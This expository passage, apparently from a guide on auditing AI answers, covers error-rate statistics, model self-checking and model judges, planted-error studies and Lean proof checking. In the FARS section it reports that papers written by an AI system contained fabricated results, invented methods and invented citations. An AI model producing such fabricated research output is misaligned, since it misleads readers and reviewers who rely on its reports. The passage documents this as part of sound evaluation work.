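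Even the 5.8% limit assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every faulty answer. If they notice only 75%, the limit rises to 5.8 / 0.75, or nearly 8%. For a checker that notices one in five, it is 29%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested model judges on conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, warns that when a judge finds no errors, this sets no limit on the true error rate unless independent human data show how much the judge misses.

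### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

The Wilson interval allows for the luck of the draw and takes the reviewers' verdicts as correct. To allow for their mistakes, the auditor needs two further numbers. One is the detection rate D, here the share of faulty answers that the whole procedure, including adjudication, identifies as faulty. The other is the false alarm rate F, the share of sound answers that it wrongly identifies as faulty. If the true error rate is t, the formula for faulty answer keys applies here too, with faulty answers in place of right ones:

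observed rate = D × t + F × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

t = (observed rate − F) / (D − F)

If reviewers catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, the audit's 20% gives an estimated error rate of (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 17.6%. With no false alarms (F = 0), the estimate is 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 22%.

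So the true rate behind the same 24 flagged answers can be higher or lower than 20%. If it is 17.6%, about 21 answers are faulty, and the reviewers catch 19 of them. They also wrongly flag five of the 99 sound answers. The false alarm rate is only half the miss rate, but it applies to nearly five times as many answers, so there are more false alarms than missed errors. An auditor who planted errors but never tested the reviewers on sound answers would adjust the 20% upward, although the true rate is lower. With these reviewers, the observed rate is too high when fewer than a third of the answers are faulty and too low when more are.

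The formula needs D to be the share of faulty answers that reviewers catch, so the 90% from the capture-recapture estimate is the wrong figure to use. It is the share of individual errors found, since A and B appeared to have found 36 of 40. The two rates can differ widely. Reviewers who have a 75% chance of finding each error will notice at least one in about 94% of the answers that contain two. *Catching One in Five* has a similar mismatch, because its detection rate is for types of failure and its error rate is for turns in a conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as an illustration.

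To measure D and F properly, the auditor needs a calibration set, a separate collection of answers whose quality other specialists have established. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the corrected rate that accounts for the uncertainty in D and F. The paper is about model judges, but the same mathematics applies to people. If the procedure had caught 45 of 50 faulty answers in the calibration set and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 sound ones, the interval for the invented audit would be about 8% to 28%.

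That interval is wider than the uncorrected 14% to 28%, even with 150 calibration answers. More of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate than from the detection rate, although the calibration set has twice as many sound answers as faulty ones. Lee and colleagues suggest testing a few answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining effort in the way that narrows the interval most. When errors are uncommon, this will often mean checking more sound answers.

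The correction stops working when reviewers can barely tell sound answers from faulty ones, because D − F is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about model judges. With a detection rate (D) of 30% and a false alarm rate (F) of 15%, an observed rate of 20% becomes 33%, and 22% becomes 47%. A result that moves 14 points because of two or three answers is not worth reporting. If the observed rate is lower than F, the formula gives a negative number, and false alarms alone could account for everything the reviewers marked.

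D and F can also change from one model to the next. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the observed rate from 20% to 15%. If D and F stay the same, the true rate has dropped from 17.6% to 11.8%. But if the new version's errors are harder to spot and the detection rate D falls to 65%, the true rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) ≈ 16.7%, and the model has hardly improved. A calibration set made from an old model's answers would not reveal the drop in D.

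### When answers are not independent

The intervals so far depend on the 120 answers being independent pieces of evidence, which they often aren't. An auditor might pick 20 topics and ask six questions on each, so that one specialist can review all six answers. If the model wrongly treats it as settled that people only have duties they can fulfil, it may make that mistake in all six answers on moral responsibility, and the six errors would then come from a single fault.

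A standard formula shows how much evidence is left. With m answers per topic, the effective number of answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the answers on a topic are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers on different topics, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. If ρ is 0.5, the 120 answers are worth 120 / 3.5, or about 34. The Wilson interval for the 20% then widens from 14–28% to 10–36%. After the correction for detection and false alarms, the range is roughly 4% to 38%. Six times as many topics with one answer each would have cost more in reviewers, but it would have brought the range back to 8–28%.

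The auditor can calculate an interval without guessing ρ. A computer draws 20 topics at random from the 20 in the audit, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate from all the answers on those topics. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, used this method. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. To calculate the interval, the researchers redrew whole papers 10,000 times, each time also varying the model's detection and false alarm rates within their uncertainty.

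The same problem arises whenever an audit counts one thing repeatedly, such as by treating five runs of the same question as five questions, or ten claims from one answer as ten answers. When several checkers examine the same planted error, their results depend partly on how hard that error is to find. The statistical analysis in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* therefore grouped results by planted error, with 145 errors in all.

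### What a report has to state

A reader who sees only a headline such as "experts found serious errors in 20% of answers" can't tell whether the true rate could be 5% or 35%. The table lists the information needed to judge the figure, filled in for the invented audit with six answers on each topic.

| What to state | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| What the model was and when it answered | Exact version, settings and dates |
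| Where the questions came from | 20 topics drawn at random from a log of real use, six questions on each |
| What counted as a serious error | One that would change what the reader concludes or does |
| Who reviewed, and for how long | Two specialists working separately, an hour per answer |
| What each reviewer found | A 30 errors, B 24, shared 18; none unresolved |
| Estimated errors missed by both | About 4 from the overlap, 12 from planted errors |
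| Observed error rate | 24 of 120 answers, 20% |
| Detection rate for answers | 45 of 50 faulty answers, 90% |
| False alarm rate for answers | 5 of 100 sound answers, 5% |
| Corrected rate and interval | 17.6%, roughly 4% to 38% |
| Likely blind spots | Both reviewers trained in the same tradition |

The counts matter more than the percentages because readers can use them to redo the calculation under their own assumptions. For example, someone who thinks adjudication removed every false alarm can set F to zero and get 22%. The planted errors and the calibration answers should also be available, at least to other auditors, because a 90% detection rate is hard to interpret without seeing how difficult the planted errors were to find.

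Without a calibration set, the auditor can publish the observed rate and show what the estimated error rate would be under a few plausible values of D and F. In philosophy this will often be the only option, because a calibration set requires answers that specialists agree are sound, and they may not agree on many.

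## Whether models can check their own answers and each other's

Specialists' time has limited every audit described so far. A model judge can read thousands of answers in a day, so it could help specialists cover many more answers even if it caught only some of the errors they would. The simplest version is self-checking, in which a model reviews its own answer.

### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Some of a model's errors are slips in steps it usually gets right, and others come from gaps in its knowledge. Self-checking should help with slips but do little about gaps, because rereading an answer doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

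The main reason to expect self-checking to work is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. One multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 × 97, while finding those factors takes a lot of trial division. Noticing that an answer relies on a contested premise isn't easier in this way, because it takes the same knowledge of the literature that would have prevented the mistake.

Repeating a test gives a rough idea of how many errors are slips. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, such as the machine setting that delivers a prescribed dose of radiation. Five of the cheaper models took the test twice, a day apart. Depending on the model, 51% to 90% of the questions failed the first time were failed again, so at most about half of those errors were slips that a fresh attempt would have corrected. The four best models together gave only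 nine answers that the grading program marked wrong. Four of these followed an official shielding report on points where the test departed from it or was unclear. Three of the five real errors were misplaced decimal points, which a second look would probably have caught.

A model may also be too lenient with text that reads like its own. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) guarded against this by having an OpenAI model judge reviews written by an Anthropic model. They also rewrote human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the style affected the verdict.

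Models also tend to go along with what a user seems to expect. If a user insists that a correct step is wrong, the model may abandon it. A model can take even a neutral request to check an answer as a hint that the answer contains a mistake.

In the best-known experiment on self-checking, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and it often fell because the models abandoned correct answers. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the models from revising answers that were already correct.

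A small invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its review fixes 25% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains five and loses eight, so its score drops to 77. If someone with the answer key lets it revise only the wrong answers, the score rises to 85. In general, with accuracy a, a fix rate f and a spoil rate s, self-checking changes the accuracy by

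(1 − a) × f − a × s

When a model is 80% accurate, self-checking helps only if the share of right answers it spoils is less than a quarter of the share of wrong answers it fixes. At 95% accuracy, the share spoiled must be less than a nineteenth of the share fixed, so self-checking has to be more reliable to help a more accurate model.

The models Huang and colleagues tested are long obsolete. Current models reason at length before they answer and recheck some of their steps. That should remove many slips, but it helps less when a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

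### A missing correction in radiotherapy

One of Nusrat's calculations is an unusually clear example of such a gap. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. In these problems, the calibration point is slightly further from the source than the point being treated, so the patient receives a stronger dose than the calibration figure. The physicist has to correct for the difference, or the patient gets 3% to 6.5% too much radiation.

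Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 problems. When Nusrat ran the model again at a high reasoning setting, it still omitted the correction in 14. Five of the original answers included the claim that the arrangement needed no correction, which is true of machines that physicists calibrate differently. A reader who half remembers the rule would probably accept that explanation.

Nusrat then gave the model 20 cases of this calculation, each in several forms. The model did the calculation itself, checked a colleague's worksheet that omitted the correction, and checked the colleague's wrong result without the working. It also checked correct versions of the worksheet and the result.

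Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets and all 20 wrong results. It rejected 19 of the 20 correct results, each time proposing its own wrong number. An auditor who relied on this checker would have done worse than with no checker.

GPT-6 Luna's results are harder to explain as a gap in knowledge, because it applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out. Every number in those worksheets followed from the formulas shown, so checking only the colleague's steps would not reveal the error. The model had to identify which step was missing.

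Hiding the working can also make a model check less accurately. Claude Opus 5.5 did all 20 calculations correctly and caught the errors in all 20 faulty worksheets. When it saw only the colleague's result, it accepted six of the 20 wrong results and rejected six correct ones, usually because it had left out the correction when recalculating. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught every error with or without the working.

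These are 20 versions of one problem, which Nusrat picked because models had already failed on it, so the counts don't show how common such failures are. The models were also checking a colleague's work, so the experiment didn't test whether they are more lenient towards their own. But it does show that an auditor can't infer how well a model checks from how well it answers, even on the same problem.

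Five of the best models found at least 96.7% of the planted errors in Nusrat's full set of checking tasks and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. However, most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the final result by 5% or more. A simple program that does no calculation and only flags unusual results would have found 37% of the errors.

### Looking in the right place and giving the wrong verdict

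Checking clinical notes takes a different kind of judgment, because there is often no calculation to redo. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used pairs of notes that differ in one sentence. For example, the faulty note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* where the correct one names *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model labeled each note separately as correct or faulty, and passed a pair only if it got both right.

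Flipping a coin for each note would pass 25% of the pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that because they often gave both notes in a pair the same verdict, which never passes. The best model passed 28%. The smallest Gemma model flagged 94% of the faulty notes but also 93% of the correct ones, and passed fewer than 5% of the pairs.

F1, the usual score for such tests, hides this failure. It combines the detection rate with the share of flags that point to a real error. A model that flags every note in a set of 100 faulty and 100 correct ones has a detection rate of 100%, and half of its flags are right. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, which looks respectable even though the model can't tell faulty notes from correct ones. On one of the four test sets, the three models with the highest F1 passed the fewest pairs.

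When models judged a faulty note from the same test set, the evidence they cited included the altered sentence 69% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. But they often cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note too, and flagged both. They may have identified the diagnosis as the part of the note most worth questioning without being able to determine which diagnosis was right. Zhang and Beheshti add that some models may simply have cited the most prominent medical term.

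Zhang and Beheshti also tried a prompt that told the models to answer "no error" when in doubt. This caused seven of the 15 models to switch from flagging most notes to flagging a minority on at least one test set. It didn't make the models much better at distinguishing notes with errors from notes without them, so an auditor who adjusts a prompt until the number of errors looks plausible may only be changing how readily the model flags errors.

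All 15 models tested were open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. None had more than 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the one test set given to GPT-5 mini, which has since been superseded, it passed 42% of the pairs, while the best of the 15 passed 24%. The study is therefore poor evidence about the best current checkers. Its method is still useful because a checker gets no credit for flagging everything.

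In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues asked specialists in dietetics and mental health which of two answers was better. A model judge chose the same answer as the specialists 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, when chance would give about half. That judge is now obsolete, and choosing the better answer is a different task from finding errors in it.

Newer judges still have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports tests on AI-written clinical notes from which the researchers had removed information. One of the best set-ups found 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. Another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. In the most comparable study, physicians working without the source document did no better, catching about a quarter to a third. In a philosophical argument, the omission might be a well-known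 objection.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

The strongest evidence for using models as checkers comes from an October 2026 preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 models the papers with planted errors that Schroter and colleagues had sent to 607 journal reviewers. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the reviewers found 27% of the errors, while the models found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best.

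The original experiment has been public since 2008, so the models could have seen the papers, or a description of the errors, during training. The team therefore added a second set of randomised trials, published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these newer papers, which is the higher figure in Gomenyuk's report. The like-for-like comparison with the human reviewers uses the original papers, in which Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the reviewers found 27%.

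If Opus 5.5 had only remembered the 2008 papers, its score should have dropped on the new ones. But the new papers don't rule out that it was already familiar with the types of error. Any course on trial methods covers biased allocation of patients to groups and missing ethical approval, two of the problems Gomenyuk mentions. A model trained on thousands of such courses and guidelines has already learned to look for these faults. It might still miss a fault that nobody has listed.

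Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed key without knowing which reviewer had written them. Using models as graders is less of a concern here because checking whether a review mentions a known error is much easier than finding the error. Both graders and the top scorer, Opus 5.5, come from Anthropic, so its small lead over GPT-6.1 Sol, which found 94%, is weak evidence that it is the better reviewer. But no plausible bias among the graders could explain the gap between 27% and 96%.

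The human figure probably understates how well people would do in an audit, because some of the journal reviewers seem to have stopped looking early. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper and had no reason to stop early. Their lead may come partly from thoroughness, which is as useful in an audit as expertise.

The more serious limitation is that checking a model's criticisms against a list of planted errors doesn't measure false alarms. Gomenyuk recommends treating the models as something like a spelling checker. That understates the value of a tool that finds nearly all standard methodological errors, but its usefulness depends on how many of its other criticisms are wrong.

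### How often a model's criticisms are right

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those of the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

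That comparison slightly favours the models, because *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* restricted them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who makes only their best five points will have a higher average. The three models also raised more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of those mistakes came from limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers, and exaggerating minor problems. Limited subfield knowledge matters most for specialist errors.

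Those models date from late 2025. King and Worthington tested a later one, Claude Opus 4.8, against unusually good human reviews from a Harvard service that pays specialists well to help academics improve their drafts. The test covered 134 reviews of 124 papers. The judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, and former journal editors who compared a sample also preferred them. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and the share of claims that were incorrect was about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

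This makes it less likely that the high detection rates in Rust's study come from the models listing everything that could be wrong, although the models and papers were different. It is also encouraging for philosophy, since some of the manuscripts were purely qualitative. But a claim can describe a manuscript accurately and still be wrong about the field. King and Worthington also had no list of the errors in each paper, so they could show that the AI wrote better reviews but not what share of the errors it found.

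Other comparisons test whether AI or human reviews better predict which papers a conference will accept. This favours human reviews, because they help decide acceptance. Acceptance is also a poor standard for judging which reviews are right, since the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they tested different models on different kinds of error, and some did not measure false alarms. The table gives some of the results that include both rates. The first two rows come from the clinical notes in Zhang and Beheshti's study, the next three from Nusrat's test with only the colleague's result shown, and the last from the study of omissions.

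| Checker | What it checked | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | Clinical notes | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3-32B | Clinical notes | 69% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Radiation calculations | 90% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Radiation calculations | 99% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Radiation calculations | 100% | 2% |
| One of the best judge set-ups | Omissions in clinical notes | 37% | 6% |

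The useless Gemma model looks nearly as good as Gemini if we compare only detection rates. Even Sonnet's 11% false alarm rate is high when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong, Sonnet will flag 99 of them along with 1,089 correct ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. Someone has to sort through the rest, and Sonnet's suggested corrections don't help, because in this test the "corrected" value was wrong in every false alarm.

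Much of the improvement comes from newer and larger models. On the same calculations with the same planted errors, the strongest models of autumn 2026 raised few false alarms, while some of the weaker ones raised a great many. A result from a small or old model is therefore weak evidence of what the best current model will miss. Results also depend on the error chosen, since some current models failed badly on the radiotherapy correction.

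Planted errors also tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same judge scored 0.94 on errors that researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors that physicians curated. Both the detection rate and the false alarm rate were much higher on real AI-written notes than on the test's planted omissions.

Part of the difficulty with natural errors is deciding what counts as one. Depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied, the share of the real notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. The same output from a checker will have a much higher false alarm rate under the lenient standard than under the strict one, so the auditor has to set the standard before measuring the checker. The range could be just as wide in philosophy, where almost any premise has a critic somewhere.

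*SciReview* uses more realistic planted errors. Specialists put plausible conceptual mistakes into research texts, leaving out any that a reader could look up, so the errors come close to the definition of a specialist error. None of the three models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, often found every error in a text. *SciReview* set the difficulty by trying out the errors on several leading models, so the results understate how well models would do on ordinary mistakes. The results still suggest that very high scores on standard errors of method won't automatically carry over to conceptual errors.

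Mathematics offers some evidence about errors that nobody planted. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. The post also gives results from a search for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026. About 6% had a major error, which required reworking a central claim, and 30% had a minor error with a simple fix. Counterexamples are ideal for this purpose because a mathematician can verify them without trusting whoever found them.

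Of 137 papers from August and September, only two (1.5%) had a major error. If more authors had started checking their drafts with AI, that could explain the fall, though the second sample is small. It could also make the newer papers look better than they are. Checking a draft with a model removes errors the model can detect, so a later search with a similar model will find fewer errors, regardless of how many remain that it can't detect.

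### When different models make the same mistake

Having a different model check the answer can remedy the weaknesses of self-checking if the second model has information the first one lacks. GPT-6.1 Sol would have caught Sonnet 5.5's missing correction every time, but GPT-6 Luna, made by the same company as Sol, would usually have overlooked it.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 17, 16 and 18 of the 20 faulty worksheets, so together they raised at most nine objections. A majority vote rejects a worksheet only if at least two models object to it, which could have happened for at most four worksheets. The vote would therefore have passed at least 16 faulty worksheets, even though the models come from two companies. Rejecting a worksheet after a single objection would have caught at most nine, and would also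 have rejected correct work whenever any one of the three models raised a false alarm.

Models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier evidence on faulty answer keys showed, probably because they learn from much of the same text. A second model from a different company may therefore miss the same errors, so the auditor should choose one by its measured detection rate on the kind of error in question.

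AI reviewers' criticisms also overlap more than those of human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* puts the overlap at 21% between different AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. Some of that difference may come from the limit of five points per paper, since two short lists of main problems are more likely to match than two long ones. The shared criticisms may also be correct, so agreement isn't bad in itself.

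Two models may share blind spots, as two specialists from the same school do, which makes it harder to estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap in what they find. A specialist and a model are a better pair because they differ more in what they notice. About a quarter of the points that the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review of the same paper.

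## Dividing the work between specialists, models and formal checks

Before the reviewers start, the auditor can sort the claims in an answer by what could settle each one. Specialists then don't have to spend time confirming page numbers that they could spend on the premises only they would question.

### Sorting the claims

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann published a theorem about disagreement. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. In this invented example, a chatbot explains the theorem and makes four claims:

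| Claim | What can settle it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann published the theorem in 1976. | Lookup | A non-specialist or a program |
| If you think something 30% likely and then see evidence that is twice as likely if it is true, your new estimate should be 46%. | Execution | A program that does the calculation |
| The equality of the two estimates follows from the assumptions. | Proof checking | A proof checker, once someone has confirmed the formal statement |
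| Economists agree that people start from the same probabilities. | Judgment | A specialist |

Only a specialist would see the error in the last claim. Many economic models assume that people start from the same probabilities, so a web search would seem to confirm the claim, but economists have argued for decades about whether the assumption is reasonable.

A non-specialist or a model can sort the claims, but some claims need splitting first. For example, a citation can be split into whether the paper exists, which can be looked up, and whether it supports the conclusion, which may require judgment. Claims that are hard to place should go to the specialist.

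The most harmful mistake is treating a contested premise as a fact to look up, which could easily happen with the claim about what economists agree on. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the claims that others have cleared. They also need to see the whole answer, because a list of claims won't include omissions or unstated assumptions.

AI-written papers show how much checking could be done without specialists. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers with no human help along the way. Volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, and had to check each manuscript against its code, experiment logs and raw outputs. The table lists the six most common problems and adds what could settle each one.

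| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that recorded an integrity violation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 | Judgment |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 | Mostly lookup |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 | 4 | Judgment |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 | Comparison with the code |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 | Comparison with the logs, or execution |
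| Invented citations | 16 | 13 | Lookup |

A program or a competent programmer could have found many of these problems before a specialist opened the paper. The most common complaint was that an experiment didn't test what it was supposed to test, which is harder to judge without a specialist.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the audit reliably finds the code-related failures, but the total number of such failures was unknown. No group reviewed the papers without the files, so we can't tell how many problems only the files revealed. An automated reviewer that read the papers alone gave them an average of 5.00 out of 10, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers. The missing files may explain part of that gap, and the automated reviewer's general tendency to score higher may explain the rest.

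### What a proof checker can find

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In practice, a computer does the checking. In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, a person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

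The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The work exposed errors in specialists' published articles. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The Lean proof takes a different route at that point, according to the project's site, Cureton, Ilin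 and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

A proof checker can also find errors that specialists overlook because they share an assumption. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom's system flagged a step in the proof of Aumann's theorem that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called his colleagues, they replied that it made sense and "Aumann knows this". A second reviewer with the same training might well have passed that step too.

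### Checking that the statement is the intended one

A proof checker verifies a proof of whatever statement someone typed in, which may not be the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

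Someone would notice that mistake, because no proof of the statement would compile. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, since the checker accepts the proof and nobody has a reason to look again.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mismatches between the intended and the formal statement into 28 types. Some come from confusing "and" with "or", dropping a condition or shifting the range of a sum. Others come from Lean's conventions and are easy to overlook, because a formula can look just like the one in the textbook but compute something else. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

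Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect mismatches. It had an F1 score of 0.88 on a test with planted mismatches, but flagging every pair would have scored about 0.86, because about three quarters of the pairs were mismatched. On a collection of naturally occurring mistakes, the model found 65% of the mismatches, and 55% of its flags were right. GPT-5 mini, without special training, found 68%, and 82% of its flags were right. Newer models probably do better, but on this evidence someone who knows the subject should still read the statement.

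Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the list left out a simple group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail, so the proof is good evidence against that mistake. It is weaker evidence against an extra entry, since the list would still include every simple group.

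Sometimes the code doesn't even state the theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code verifies its main theorem.

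After confirming the statement, the auditor has to compile the code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The auditor also has to look for unfinished steps and added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025), who works with Lean, thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for unproved steps.

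### Proofs that people find hard to read

*Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who described OpenAI's manuscripts as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It also quotes OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, which called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

An auditor who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need a readable proof if the formal statement is right and the Lean code compiles. Bad writing is a bigger problem in manuscripts without Lean code, three of which have already been retracted because of a sign error.

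In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it himself. He is right that a formal check is no substitute for understanding, but unlike with most authorities, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

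A formal check is also weak evidence that the argument in the manuscript is sound. A model writing a Lean proof can replace a faulty step with a sound one, and Lean will then accept the proof even though the written version is still wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it means that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the written reasoning. Bastounis et al. also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often translations go wrong in practice.

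If an answer explains why something is true, a specialist still needs to read the explanation, even when a formal check has confirmed the conclusion.

Proof checkers can check much less in philosophy. Weinberg thinks some philosophical questions are solvable in principle, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. A program can test validity once someone has put the argument into symbols. But a specialist has to decide whether the symbols capture what a word such as "can" or "duty" means in the argument.

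### Having people and models mark the same answers

People and models can both mark the claims that need judgment. *JuICE* (2026) did this for cultural errors, which local readers notice but outsiders often miss. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One kind of error places a character in Bangladesh in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, because Bangladesh has coffee shops.

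Two native speakers and two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked errors in each text. Each native speaker then validated the other's marks, and both validated the models' marks. A mark entered the final list of 7,470 errors only if everyone who validated it agreed.

Gemini made an average of 4.9 marks per text and GPT made 3.3, compared with 2.3 for the native speakers. But subtle problems, such as those with tone, connotation or missing context, made up 46.5% of the errors the native speakers found, compared with 39.1% of Gemini's and 24.0% of GPT's. The researchers later tested a range of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the finished list. None found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked, and the six best found only 19% to 31% of the places where the text lacked essential cultural context.

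These judges are several model generations old, and cultural errors differ from academic ones. Still, an auditor who had used only the models would have missed many of the errors that take local knowledge to see. An audit should use the same independent marking, but send disputed marks to adjudication rather than discard them.

### Why reviewers should mark first

The native speakers in *JuICE* agreed with 84% to 93% of the models' marks, depending on the country and language, but with only 64% to 87% of each other's. This may be because the models marked more mistakes that were obvious and so easy to confirm. People may also accept a mark too readily when it comes with a fluent explanation.

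There is some reason to suspect the latter. Fewer than half of the marks made by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 matched the finished list. The list may be missing real errors, or the validators may have agreed too readily with the earlier models. The study can't settle this, because nobody planted false marks to see whether the validators would reject them.

Reviewers can miss errors if they see the model's marks too early. As an invented example, suppose some answers contain 20 errors. A specialist working alone finds 12 of them. A model marks 15 of the errors, including nine of the specialist's 12, and the specialist accepts four out of five of the model's correct marks. If the specialist searches first and then checks the model's marks, they accept about five of the six new errors, for a total of about 17. If the specialist only checks the model's marks, the total is 12, the same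 as without the model.

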